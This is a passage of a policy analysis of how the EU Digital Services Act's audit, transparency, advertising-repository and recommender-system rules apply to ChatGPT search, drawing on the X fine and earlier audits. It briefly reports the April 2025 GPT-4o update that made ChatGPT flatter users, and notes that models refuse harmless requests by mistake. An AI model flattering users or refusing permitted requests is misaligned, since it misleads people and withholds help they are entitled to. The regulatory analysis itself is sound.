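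The repository matters more because the DSA's ban on advertising based on profiling with sensitive data covers only platforms, as The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* notes. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, has asked whether existing EU rules can prevent advertising based on sensitive information that people share with AI systems, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads’ use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026). Data protection law still applies, but the repository could let outsiders see which companies ask for such ads.

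### How X's repository fell short

The most detailed guide to what the Commission expects is its decision of 5 December 2025 against X. The Commission fined X €120 million for faults in its advertising repository and two other breaches. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes these faults.

Users of the tool had to fill in three fields: one member state, one advertiser from a list, and a time period. They could not search the whole EU at once, or by an advertisement's content, payer or targeting. The tool was therefore of little use to someone who did not already know which advertiser to look for.

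X also made every search slow. The tool always checked for a result 100 times, once every two seconds, so each report took three minutes and 20 seconds, even if it was empty. At that speed, looking up 50 advertisers in all 27 member states one after another would take 75 hours.

X's repository was also incomplete. A French research institute found that it contained only 58 per cent of the advertisements shown to a sample of French users, and the Commission's own research supported this finding. This was probably because X could not retrieve advertisements from suspended or deleted accounts. If an advertiser deleted a post, its content also disappeared from the repository, despite the duty to keep it for a year. The API returned only an error message, even to users who paid $100 for access.

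SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* lists the advertisement's content and topic, and the legal entity paying for it, among the information missing from X's advertising records.

X argued that the Commission had not given it enough guidance, and also relied on the conclusions of its independent audit. In *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission still found that X had breached Article 39. OpenAI would therefore be unwise to wait for guidelines before building a repository. The first questions may also come quickly, since the Commission wrote to X about Articles 38 and 39 roughly six weeks after X's duties began.

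Most of these faults would be easy to avoid in a new system. In the foam roller example, a researcher should be able to search for "back pain" across every advertiser and member state, and find the entry even if Dosclair has since closed its account. But if the repository leaves out the hints, that search will miss Dosclair's advertisement, which never mentions back pain.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a repository yet. It did not mention one on its DSA help page as of the end of October 2026.

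### Whether choosing sources is recommending

Article 38 requires designated services "that use recommender systems" to offer, for each such system, at least one option that is not based on profiling. It uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which includes evaluating a person's health, interests, behaviour or location.

OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT search has no recommender system because it writes an answer, whereas Google ranks a list of links. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that an algorithm still selects which sources to fetch, use and cite, but that the written answer makes it harder to tell which information the system has prioritised.

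The DSA's broad definition includes systems that suggest or prioritise information in response to a search, or otherwise determine its order or prominence. If ChatGPT finds 40 pages about back pain and cites four, it has prioritised those four. Vermeulen and Lemoine also link the way ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources to the algorithmic curation that the DSA addresses.

The option without profiling probably applies to search engines, although the definition of a recommender system helps OpenAI by referring only to systems used by an "online platform". The omission of search engines may be a drafting accident. Article 38 named only platforms in the version of the law dated 21 September 2022, but the final wording, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, adds very large search engines. A court is unlikely to accept a reading that gives this addition no effect. The law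 firm Freshfields also treats the option as binding on search engines.

Choosing and displaying sources therefore probably counts as recommending. The term is much harder to apply to an answer that the model writes from its training alone, because the model has no set of pages to choose from. Other features that pick items for the user, such as product suggestions, could be separate recommender systems that need their own options without profiling.

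### Three ways to search without profiling

Suppose the woman in Lille told ChatGPT in November that she distrusts doctors and prefers alternative medicine. In January she asks about her back. If ChatGPT has saved the earlier remark, it may choose pages about acupuncture over advice from a health authority. She might prefer that answer, but she would not know that another user had received different sources.

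Olaizola Rosenblat classifies this kind of lasting memory as profiling when it shapes answers. That seems right in this example, because ChatGPT uses personal data to predict what the woman will want to read. It is less clear when ChatGPT uses information that a user has deliberately saved, such as a request for answers in French, because this involves little evaluation of the person.

Turning off memory would stop the November remark from affecting the January answer, and OpenAI already lets users keep it off permanently. But if the woman mentions her distrust of doctors earlier in the same conversation, ChatGPT can still take it into account. The instructions users write for all their chats may also contain personal details, so OpenAI would have to check whether those details still influence the choice of sources.

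**Temporary chat** has much the same effect on memory as the memory setting, and the same weakness within a conversation. It is less convenient as a standing option because the user has to start a separate kind of chat. It also currently has no advertisements, so if OpenAI made it the official option under Article 38, everyone who chose it would avoid advertising. This gives the company a commercial reason to prefer the memory setting.

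ChatGPT could select sources using only the latest message. This would come closest to removing profiling, but it would make conversation difficult. If the woman asked "Which of those is safe during pregnancy?", the search system would lack the earlier messages needed to interpret "those". She would have to repeat the whole question each time, as with an ordinary search engine.

The choice between these options depends on whether using the current conversation counts as profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat leaves this open, but points out that people may reveal their job, health, politics or emotions in a single session. In a complaint about YouTube, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says that in an option without profiling, automated analysis of a user's personal data must not determine what the user sees or in what order. On that view, turning memory off might not be enough to avoid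 profiling.

OpenAI could compromise by letting the search system use previous messages to understand a question, but not to predict which sources the woman would like. The legal definition of profiling leaves room for this because working out that "those" refers to stretches does not evaluate anything about her, whereas inferring from her earlier remarks that she would prefer acupuncture does.

A regulator could test this without access to OpenAI's systems by asking ChatGPT the same question after two conversations that differ only in an irrelevant personal detail. If the sources ChatGPT cited after each conversation differed over hundreds of runs by more than chance would explain, the option would still depend on that detail. The results would be harder to interpret if the detail were relevant, as pregnancy is to advice about exercise.

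None of the three options deals with OpenAI's age prediction, which relies partly on the general topics a user discusses and is therefore profiling in the ordinary legal sense. OpenAI could argue that age prediction is a safety filter separate from the recommender system. That defence would be reasonable if the prediction were used only to block unsuitable material, but weaker if it also changed which news sites or health pages ChatGPT prioritised.

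Users must also be able to find the option. Article 27 requires platforms to make such a choice easily accessible, but it does not bind search engines, so OpenAI may have more freedom to put the option in a settings menu. Hiding it would still be risky. In the Netherlands, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the option without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. The court ordered Meta to change its interfaces, and Fabbri reports that Meta dropped its objections to that ruling on appeal.

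OpenAI already offers memory controls and temporary chats, but its DSA page, as updated at the end of October, did not present either as the option without profiling that Article 38 requires.

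## Independent audits and the compliance function

From the application date, OpenAI must have internal staff who check its compliance with the DSA. It must also pay an outside organisation to audit its compliance at least once a year. The internal staff organise the audit, which also covers their own work.

### The compliance officers

Article 41 requires a compliance function of one or more officers who are independent of the company's operations. At OpenAI, they could not belong to the teams that build ChatGPT or sell its advertisements. The officers must also have enough authority and resources, and access to the company's management body.

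OpenAI's compliance officer would presumably report to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited in Dublin. If executives in California decide when a new model launches, reporting to that board may give the officer little influence over the launch.

The head of the compliance function must be a senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can warn it about systemic risks and breaches of the law. Nobody can remove the head without the management body's prior approval, but that body can dismiss the head without a regulator's agreement. OpenAI must give the head's name and contact details to the Commission and Coimisiún na Meán.

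The compliance officers must make sure that OpenAI identifies its systemic risks, reports on them properly and takes suitable measures to reduce them. They also organise the audit, advise managers and employees, monitor compliance and cooperate with the regulators. If OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a longer-lasting memory, for example, a compliance officer would ask whether the launch needed its own risk assessment and keep a record of the reasoning. If the product team refused to do an assessment, the officer would go to the board, but Article 41 does not give the officer the power to veto the launch.

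The management body must approve the company's strategies for dealing with systemic risks and review them at least once a year. It must also take an active part in decisions about those risks, and it is accountable for the compliance function's independence.

Auditors have rarely faulted platforms' compliance with this part of the law. In its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG, which itself carries out DSA audits, compared the second round of audit reports. Between 88 and 96 per cent of the opinions on each paragraph of Article 41 were positive, and all the negative ones concerned a single platform. Auditors' other comments were mostly about paperwork, such as missing approvals or thin evidence of reporting lines. These opinions are good evidence that the compliance functions exist, but they do little to show that the functions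 have ever stopped or delayed a launch.

### Who may audit OpenAI

OpenAI chooses its own auditor, as Olaizola Rosenblat points out, and pays the bill. Article 37 tries to limit the resulting dependence with several conditions:

- The auditor must not have sold OpenAI other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it.
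- It must not have carried out OpenAI's DSA audits for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.
- It must have proven expertise in risk management and the technical ability to do the work.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a binding act that supplements Article 37, sets out the detailed rules. Its recitals list staff training, tests of moderation systems and advice on DSA compliance among the services that can disqualify an auditor. A consultancy that helped OpenAI write its first risk assessment in December 2026 could therefore not start an audit until December 2027, too late for the first report. A firm that audits OpenAI's financial accounts could still qualify.

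Several organisations can share the audit. Each must be independent, but they can meet the expertise requirement jointly. OpenAI could hire an accounting firm to examine its procedures and a laboratory to test its models, which may be sensible because few organisations are good at both.

### What the auditor examines

The audit covers every duty in the DSA's chapter on due diligence that applies to the service, from clear terms and conditions to the advertising repository, and any commitments the provider has made under the DSA's codes of conduct. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that the code on disinformation was added to the audits in the third round, but only for companies that have signed it.

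Before work starts, OpenAI and the auditor must sign an agreement that lists every duty to be audited, and the auditor must attach the agreement to the report. They will therefore have to decide whether ChatGPT is also a hosting service, which would add Articles 16 to 18, and whether the audit of risk assessment covers conversations without a web search. Their decisions do not bind the Commission, but an omission from the list would show how narrowly OpenAI reads the law.

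The delegated regulation also sets the deadline for the first report, which Article 37 does not specify. The audited period begins on the application date, and the auditor must complete the report within a year of that date. If OpenAI received its notice on 31 August 2026, the auditor must complete the first report by the end of December 2027.

The period an auditor examines has to be shorter than a year because the auditor needs time to finish. Deloitte's *Independent Accountant's Report* (2024), the first audit of Bing, covered 25 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. On the same pattern, OpenAI's first audit might cover January to early October 2027, and the second would start where the first ended.

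OpenAI must first describe its internal controls (the checks it uses to make sure it complies), the benchmarks by which it judges itself, and how its algorithmic systems work together. The auditor can then demand any data it needs, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. The same applies to OpenAI's contractors. OpenAI may not steer the auditor's choice of methods, samples or tests.

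### How one failure decides the overall opinion

For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means that the company complied, but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks or recommends improvements. A conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", which the delegated regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence. An auditor who cannot reach that level must explain why.

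The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which must be negative if even one conclusion is negative. A company that fails to translate one document can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that ignores its systemic risks, so the conclusions on individual duties are much more informative.

When an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a time frame. OpenAI then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures.

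### Testing a service that changes its answers

The delegated regulation requires auditors to test the company's internal controls for every duty and to analyse whether the company complied. They must test the service itself where they have reasonable doubts or consider it necessary. For chat functions built on large language models, which the recitals give as an example, the auditor should first judge whether the controls are appropriate and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are.

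One such control might require every model to pass a fixed test of election questions before it goes live in ChatGPT. The auditor would check that the test is good enough to catch serious errors and that OpenAI applied it before every launch. The auditor could then ask ChatGPT its own questions, including some designed to make it fail.

ChatGPT may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so the auditor has to repeat questions to estimate how often errors happen. The auditor also has to test accounts with different memory, location and age settings, because these can change the answer. Real conversations would show more accurately what people ask, but they may contain secrets that users would not want an auditor to read. OpenAI could reduce this problem by removing names and other identifying details first.

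Models also change during the audited period, and the sampling rules require auditors to account for relevant changes to the service. OpenAI could keep old versions in a test environment, or the auditor could start early and test each new model as it is released.

The hardest problem is that there is no agreed benchmark for when OpenAI has reduced a risk enough. The delegated regulation bases the audit criteria on the company's own benchmarks. One recital suggests that if OpenAI met its own lax benchmark, the auditor should give a "positive with comments" conclusion and criticise the benchmark. But when auditing compliance with Article 35, the auditor must also analyse whether the measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and a measure that meets a lax benchmark may be none of these. An auditor could therefore justify a negative conclusion, though it would have to defend its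 own standard to OpenAI, which pays for the audit.

Google's audits offer a possible model for such a standard. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), its auditor, EY, treated it as a failure if an error rate exceeded 5 per cent or a control had not worked properly for at least 95 per cent of the period. EY could also take account of serious problems that numbers do not capture. Five per cent of a year is about 18 days. The April 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users might therefore have passed a test based only on time, because OpenAI withdrew it within days, even though it reached a very large number of people.

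An auditor of ChatGPT could measure at least the following:

| Duty | Possible sample | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks to elections | Voting questions in every official EU language, for each model version | Share of wrong or misleading answers |
| Reducing risks to mental health | Real and simulated conversations with signs of a crisis | Share without a referral to help |
| Assessing critical new functions before launch | All releases in the period | Share with a recorded decision on whether an assessment was necessary |
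| Search option without profiling | The same question from accounts with different histories | Differences in the sources cited |
| Advertising repository | Advertisements drawn at random from billing records | Share with a complete entry |

The auditor must also compare each risk before and after OpenAI introduced a measure. If the model changed at the same time, as may have happened around the launch of the teenage mode, the comparison cannot isolate the measure's effect. The auditor could avoid this problem by running the same model with and without the measure in a test environment.

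### How many answers are enough?

Suppose an auditor asks ChatGPT 400 different questions about voting in Poland and finds that 24 answers, or 6 per cent, are wrong, which is above the threshold of 5 per cent. Another 400 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* answers, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 2.3 percentage points. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4 and 8 per cent, so the auditor cannot tell with much confidence whether ChatGPT passed or failed.

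The auditor would need about 2,200 questions to shrink the margin of error to one percentage point, or nearly 53,000 to do so for all 24 official languages. ChatGPT could answer them quickly and cheaply, but checking the answers by hand would take about 4,400 hours at five minutes each. An auditor could save much of that work by using software to identify the clearly correct answers, provided people checked a sample of its decisions.

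Repeating a few questions many times does not solve the problem. If the 400 answers came from 40 questions asked ten times each, and ChatGPT answered each question the same way every time, the sample would be worth only 40 independent answers and the margin of error would be more than seven points. Even a perfect random sample would not show how serious the errors are, because a wrong office address and a wrong polling day each count as one mistake unless the auditor weights them differently.

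### The results for Google Search, Bing and other services

The first audit reports, covering 19 services, came out in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits, while X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. Tech Policy Press noted that many of the platforms already had a relationship with their auditor.

KPMG first counted 18 services with negative reports in that round, but in its 2026 study 84 per cent (16 of 19) had a negative overall opinion. The difference may be due to two services that received negative conclusions on individual duties but no overall opinion.

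In the second round, published in late 2025, auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion. Stripchat received a positive opinion and Snapchat a positive opinion with comments. The auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because of the many open Commission investigations. However, the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Temu and XNXX, both designated services, had not published a report by December 2025.

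EY audited Google Search in both rounds, and Deloitte audited Bing in both. Both search engines received a negative overall opinion in the second round. Google reports this result for Search, and Bing's can be inferred from its absence from KPMG's list of services with other results.

Google reports that EY reached a negative conclusion on 21 of the 352 duties it audited across Google's five designated services, or 6 per cent. Google had fixed 11 of these problems before the audit ended and seven more by the time it responded. Some were narrow, and Google Shopping, for example, failed one duty because a single policy on product ratings lacked a summary. Google objected that the all-or-nothing overall opinion is misleading, since one isolated or already corrected mistake is enough to make it negative. This is a fair criticism of the overall opinion, but it does not excuse the individual failures.

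A finding from the first audit of Google Search is more relevant to ChatGPT. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that EY recommended clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but did not identify any feature that should have had one. KPMG found that, a year later, auditors were still asking many services for better documentation of new products. OpenAI's auditor will probably raise the same point.

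In the second round, more than a fifth of the auditors' conclusions on each of these duties were negative:

| Duty | Negative conclusions | Binding on ChatGPT search? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people who report content what the service decided, Article 16(5) | 43% | Disputed |
| Suspending people who misuse reports or complaints, Article 23(2) | 25% | No |
| Telling people the outcome of their complaint, Article 20(5) | 24% | No |
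| Reporting on disputes and suspensions, Article 24(1) | 24% | No |
| Giving priority to trusted flaggers, Article 22(1) | 23% | No |
| Reporting on content moderation, Article 15(1) | 22% | Yes |
| Summarising the terms and conditions, Article 14(5) | 22% | Yes, from the application date |
| Publishing the terms in the languages of all member states served, Article 14(6) | 22% | Yes, from the application date |

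Half of these duties do not bind a search engine, so OpenAI may find it easier than a social network to avoid negative conclusions. Auditors also rarely reached negative conclusions on the risk duties. According to KPMG, only 5 per cent of conclusions on Article 34(1) and 9 per cent on Article 35(1) were negative, but more than 40 per cent on each were positive with comments. In about one case in six, the auditor did not reach a conclusion. The low failure rates may partly reflect how auditors approached these duties.

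### Did the auditors test what matters?

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that auditors mostly checked procedures. In YouTube's audit, for example, EY inspected how the company scored each risk, but apparently did not judge for itself how dangerous YouTube's design was. An auditor working this way could confirm that OpenAI has a thorough method for rating election risks without testing how ChatGPT answers election questions, such as when the polls close.

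EY's agreement with Meta also stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. EY often used the wording of the DSA as its test, with Meta's own definitions where the law is vague. Under one of these definitions, a user "frequently" posts illegal content only after seven infringements in a year. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a comparison of eight platforms, found a similar problem with the rule on declaring paid content by influencers. The auditors interpreted the rule in different ways but found every platform compliant.

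In the auditors' defence, the delegated regulation requires them to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks, and the first round had no settled standards for judging systemic risks. Holznagel argues that the requirement can only mean using the company's measurements, because otherwise the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own interpretation of the law. His reading is stronger, since Article 37 requires an assessment of compliance with the DSA itself. Publishing the definitions is still useful because outsiders can challenge them.

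The approach can also miss breaches. Holznagel noted that EY did not object to Facebook and Instagram's option for recommendations without profiling, although campaigners had complained that it did not stay switched on. A Dutch court later ordered Meta to change how it offered that option.

EY also declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" at YouTube, explaining that algorithms may not work consistently or precisely. KPMG and Deloitte used similar disclaimers elsewhere. For ChatGPT, such a disclaimer would exclude most of the service from the auditor's assurance, because a language model writes every answer. It would also be hard to reconcile with the delegated regulation, which requires auditors to analyse compliance "including as regards algorithmic systems". The published tests of ChatGPT's errors should give an auditor enough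 reasonable doubt to run its own tests.

### Replacing a critical auditor

X is the main example of a client putting pressure on the audit system. In the first round, its auditor, FTI, was the only one to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Among other things, X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation.

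Albert sees this as a sign that companies can escape an inconvenient auditor. He acknowledges that the DSA does not require a company to keep the same auditor, and that other EU rules force companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. AliExpress also changed auditors after the first round. A change alone is therefore not suspicious, but X changed auditors after a critical report, and BDO belonged to an industry group that advised its members to hold back in such cases.

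That group, the European Contact Group, also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. It advises that auditors should often give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. In the first round, EY left out 14 provisions for Facebook on this ground. Albert suspects the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

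The DSA allows auditors to explain why they could not reach an opinion. But missing evidence is a poor reason to stop looking, since auditors always have to work with what they can obtain, and FTI reached conclusions about X during an investigation. If the Commission opened a case about ChatGPT's risk assessment in 2027, an auditor who followed the group's advice might give no conclusion on the most important duty.

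The third round of risk reports is still coming out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that companies now treat generative AI as part of many risks. Google, for instance, has added unhealthy relationships with chatbots as a risk. OpenAI's auditor may use other companies' risk reports as evidence, so it could ask why OpenAI had left out or played down a risk that Google included.

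Unlike X, Pornhub kept an auditor that had criticised it. In the new reports, that auditor, FTI, found for the second year in a row that Pornhub did not comply with its duties to protect minors, and rejected the company's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites. Pornhub still refused to introduce the checks. Only a regulator or a court can enforce an auditor's recommendations.

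## Transparency reports and the publication of risk documents

OpenAI does not have to publish its audit report and risk assessment until well over a year after its new duties begin. It must publish content moderation statistics much sooner, by about the end of February 2027. Article 42 of the DSA contains both duties under the heading "Transparency reporting obligations", so they are easy to confuse.

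### What the regular reports count

Article 15 requires all but the smallest intermediary services to report on their content moderation at least once a year, and Article 42 shortens the interval to six months for very large services.

Inconsistencies in early reports made services hard to compare, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) therefore prescribes two templates, one for figures and one for descriptions. Providers must complete them for each service, publish them within two months of the end of the reporting period and keep them online for at least five years. They enter a zero if something could have happened but did not, and leave a row blank if it does not apply to the service.

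The templates specify which providers must fill in each row:

| Information | Providers that must report it | Required for ChatGPT search? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from member state authorities, and the time taken to respond | All intermediary services | Yes |
| Notices of illegal content, and the time taken to act | Hosting services | Disputed |
| Moderation on the provider's own initiative | All intermediary services | Yes |
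| Total number of complaints from users | All intermediary services | Yes |
| Outcomes of complaints, outside disputes, suspensions of repeat offenders | Online platforms | No |
| Use and accuracy of automated moderation | All intermediary services | Yes |
| Accuracy of automated moderation in each language | Very large platforms | No |
| Number, language skills and training of moderators | Very large platforms | No |
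| Users in each member state | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, from the application date |

OpenAI therefore does not have to disclose how many of its moderators understand Estonian, or whether its filters work worse in Greek than in English. It must still consider such differences in its risk assessment, which the public will see much later.

"Accuracy" in these reports refers to the moderation tools, not to whether ChatGPT's answers are true. The templates require three measures: accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 prompts, of which 100 break the rules. It catches 80 of them and wrongly blocks 40 harmless ones. Its accuracy, the share of all prompts it judged correctly, is 99.4 per cent. Its precision, the share of blocked prompts that broke the rules, is 67 per cent, and its recall, the share of rule-breaking prompts it caught, is 80 per cent.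 Precision and recall are more informative than accuracy, because a filter that blocked nothing would still be 99 per cent accurate.

### OpenAI's first two reports

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page links to two DSA reports, one for 17 February to 31 December 2024 and one for 2025. Each includes a written explanation and spreadsheets of detailed counts.

In both periods OpenAI reported zero orders from member state authorities. This is not unusual for a search engine, since Microsoft also reported no orders for information about Bing's users in one earlier period. But in the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 government requests for account information such as names and payment details, 75 for content such as conversations, and 10 emergency requests. In the first half of 2026 the numbers rose to 620, 146 and 28.

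Those totals cover governments in general, so perhaps none of the requests came from the EU. The zero may also result from how OpenAI defines orders. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* defines them as those issued under Articles 9 or 10 of the DSA, whereas the template covers all orders from member state authorities, "including but not limited to" those. OpenAI's count might therefore omit orders that lacked the formal elements these articles require.

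The 2025 report covers ChatGPT search, ChatGPT, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI says it published the report under Article 24(1) as well as Article 15. Article 24(1) applies only to online platforms, so OpenAI seems to accept that at least one of the five is a platform. It does not say which, though the forum is the obvious candidate.

OpenAI stated that all the moderation it carried out on its own initiative in 2024 enforced its terms and conditions. It checks content against its own rules first, and considers the law only if the content passes and someone has alleged that it is illegal. Large platforms work in much the same way. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* cites a Commission figure that 99 per cent of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms. The reports are therefore a poor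 guide to how much illegal content a service handles.

Some of OpenAI's counting methods also make its 2025 figures hard to interpret. It counts warnings to users as suspensions of the service, so the number of suspensions includes cases where the user lost no access. If it takes two actions over one piece of content, it counts both.

OpenAI's method for calculating response times can also mislead. For a broad category of notices, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, ignoring how many notices each subcategory received. Suppose a category has two subcategories, one with 1,000 notices and a median of 2 hours, and the other with three notices and a median of 100 hours. OpenAI would report 51 hours for the category, although the median for all 1,003 notices is about 2 hours.

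The 2024 report gave no error rate for automated moderation. It said that a new version of OpenAI's moderation model had improved by 42 per cent on an internal test that combines precision and recall. It did not give the starting score, so the improvement does not show how often the model was wrong.

### What changes in 2027

Under the general rules, OpenAI must publish its yearly report for 2026 by the end of February 2027. Its first report under the top-tier rules is due at almost the same time. The templates do not specify which months a newly designated service should cover first, but OpenAI could probably satisfy both duties by showing July to December separately in its 2026 figures. The next report, on January to June 2027, would be due by the end of August.

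OpenAI must report every six months only on the designated service. It could continue to publish yearly reports about its developer forum, for example. Whether it must report on ordinary chat every six months depends on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers.

The most useful addition will be the number of users in each member state. OpenAI currently publishes only one figure for the whole EU. With national figures, researchers could estimate how many people might see a wrong answer about a national election, although those figures would still exclude people who never use search.

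### Is a refused prompt a moderation decision?

The Digital Services Act defines content moderation in Article 3 as activities aimed, in particular, at detecting and addressing content that is "provided by recipients of the service" and is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. On a social network the recipients write the posts, whereas in ChatGPT they write the prompts and the model writes the answers.

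Closing an account because of what the user typed is clearly moderation. A filter that stops a prompt before it reaches the model also fits the definition fairly well, because the user provided the prompt and the filter detects and blocks it. Microsoft seems to read the law this way, since its report on Bing (Microsoft, 2025) includes AI classifiers used on search prompts and action against users who break the rules for its generative features.

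A refusal by the model is harder to classify. OpenAI could argue that it has restricted nothing the user provided, because the prompt stays in the conversation and the user loses only an answer the model would have written. A critic could reply that refusing is a way of addressing a prompt that breaks OpenAI's terms. But models also refuse harmless requests by mistake or answer only part of a question, so it is often unclear what to count.

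The templates have no row for refusals. OpenAI's list of moderation measures for 2024 includes closing accounts, disabling shared links and removing custom GPTs, but not refusing prompts. As the definition is worded, the report should probably include prompts blocked by a filter but leave out refusals by the model, which may be the most common restriction in ChatGPT.

OpenAI could fill this gap voluntarily, since the Commission's rules encourage providers to add documents. It can count at least some refusals, since it has published how many requests for images of candidates ChatGPT refused before the 2024 American election.

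Search results raise a similar problem. OpenAI lists blocking a reported search result among its moderation measures. Citing recital 77 of the DSA, Microsoft does not treat the owners of websites in Bing's index as recipients of the service, and it refers readers elsewhere for data on removed websites. Microsoft's reading is closer to the definition, but OpenAI's gives the public more information. Anyone comparing the two search engines must allow for this difference.

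Users can also report harmful answers through the form OpenAI provides under Article 16. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the form with an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. Its researchers reported 20 answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, including fictional suicide notes. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI sent only one reply within two weeks, and that reply did not identify the answer it concerned.

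If Article 16 applies, OpenAI must confirm receipt of a report and tell the person who sent it what it decided. OpenAI could object that the article covers content it stores for users, not text its own model wrote, and that a harmful answer is not necessarily illegal. The test was also small. Even if such reports count as notices, the statistics might not show that they were ignored, because providers may leave out cases in which they took no action when they calculate their median time to act. Nineteen ignored reports would raise the number of notices but not the median time.

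### When the public can read the risk assessment

Article 42(4) requires OpenAI to send regulators its risk assessment, its measures against the risks, the audit report, the audit implementation report and information about any consultations with outsiders. OpenAI must send each document once it is complete and publish them all no later than three months after it receives the audit report.

The services designated in April 2023, including Google Search and Bing, have already been through this sequence:

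| Step | Services designated in April 2023 | ChatGPT, if notified on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin, first risk assessment complete | Late August 2023 | 31 December 2026 |
| Latest date for the first audit report | Late August 2024 | 31 December 2027 |
| Latest date for publication | Late November 2024 | 31 March 2028 |

The 2023 group's first reports appeared in late 2024, about 15 months after the first assessments, which supports the calculation for ChatGPT. OpenAI can publish its assessment earlier.

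The same calculation helps explain why Temu and XNXX had published no audit report by December 2025. KPMG dates Temu's designation to 31 May 2024 and XNXX's to 10 July 2024. On this timetable, Temu had until about the end of December 2025 to publish and XNXX until about February 2026, so the missing reports were not yet proof of a breach.

Some delay is defensible because it lets readers see the company's account together with an independent opinion on it, and gives the company time to fix weaknesses before describing them in public. But 15 months is a long time for a product that changes as quickly as ChatGPT. For example, France is due to elect a president in April 2027, and voters may not be able to read OpenAI's assessment of the risks to that election until almost a year afterwards.

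Article 42(4) does not clearly state whether OpenAI must publish its second yearly assessment together with the first. If OpenAI published only the assessment that the auditor had examined, the second could stay unpublished until early 2029. The timing is also unclear for the extra assessments OpenAI must make before it launches critical new functions. These also fall under Article 34, so OpenAI should publish their results too, but it might do so long after the launch.

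### What OpenAI may remove

Article 42(5) lets OpenAI remove information from the published versions if it considers that publication might:

- disclose confidential information about the company or its users
- create significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service
- undermine public security
- harm users

OpenAI decides what to remove from the published reports and does not need a regulator's approval first. It must send the complete reports to the Commission and Coimisiún na Meán and explain each removal to them, but it does not have to publish the explanation. This rule on removals does not apply to the half-yearly statistics.

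OpenAI could easily justify some removals. A list of prompts that reliably get around ChatGPT's safeguards would help people misuse it, and excerpts from real conversations could identify users. OpenAI could also reasonably withhold the exact settings of its filters.

OpenAI would have a weaker case for removing results. If 6 per cent of ChatGPT's answers about voting in Poland were wrong, publishing that figure would embarrass OpenAI but reveal neither a trade secret nor a way to attack the service. OpenAI would also struggle to call the share of users in mental distress confidential, because it published such estimates in October 2025.

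The wording still gives OpenAI considerable discretion over what to remove, since it refers to what the provider "considers" and to what publication "might" cause. Article 37 uses a stricter test for audit reports, allowing a separate public version without information that "could reasonably be considered to be confidential". Readers of the published assessment may be unable to tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a security weakness or an awkward result. The regulators can compare the published assessment with the full version, and the Commission could object if OpenAI removed material without a valid reason.

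## Data access for regulators and researchers

OpenAI may remove passages from the risk documents it publishes, but outsiders can also ask for the data behind them. Article 40 of the DSA, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces in full, provides three routes:

| Part of Article 40 | Who can use it | What they can obtain | Who approves the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 1 to 3 | The Commission and Coimisiún na Meán | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of algorithms | Nobody |
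| Paragraphs 4 to 11 | Vetted researchers at research organisations | Non-public data | Coimisiún na Meán |
| Paragraph 12 | A wider group of researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Data that is publicly accessible in the service's interface | No regulator, since researchers deal directly with the company |

Before the DSA, researchers depended on the data that companies chose to offer, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

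### What the regulators can demand

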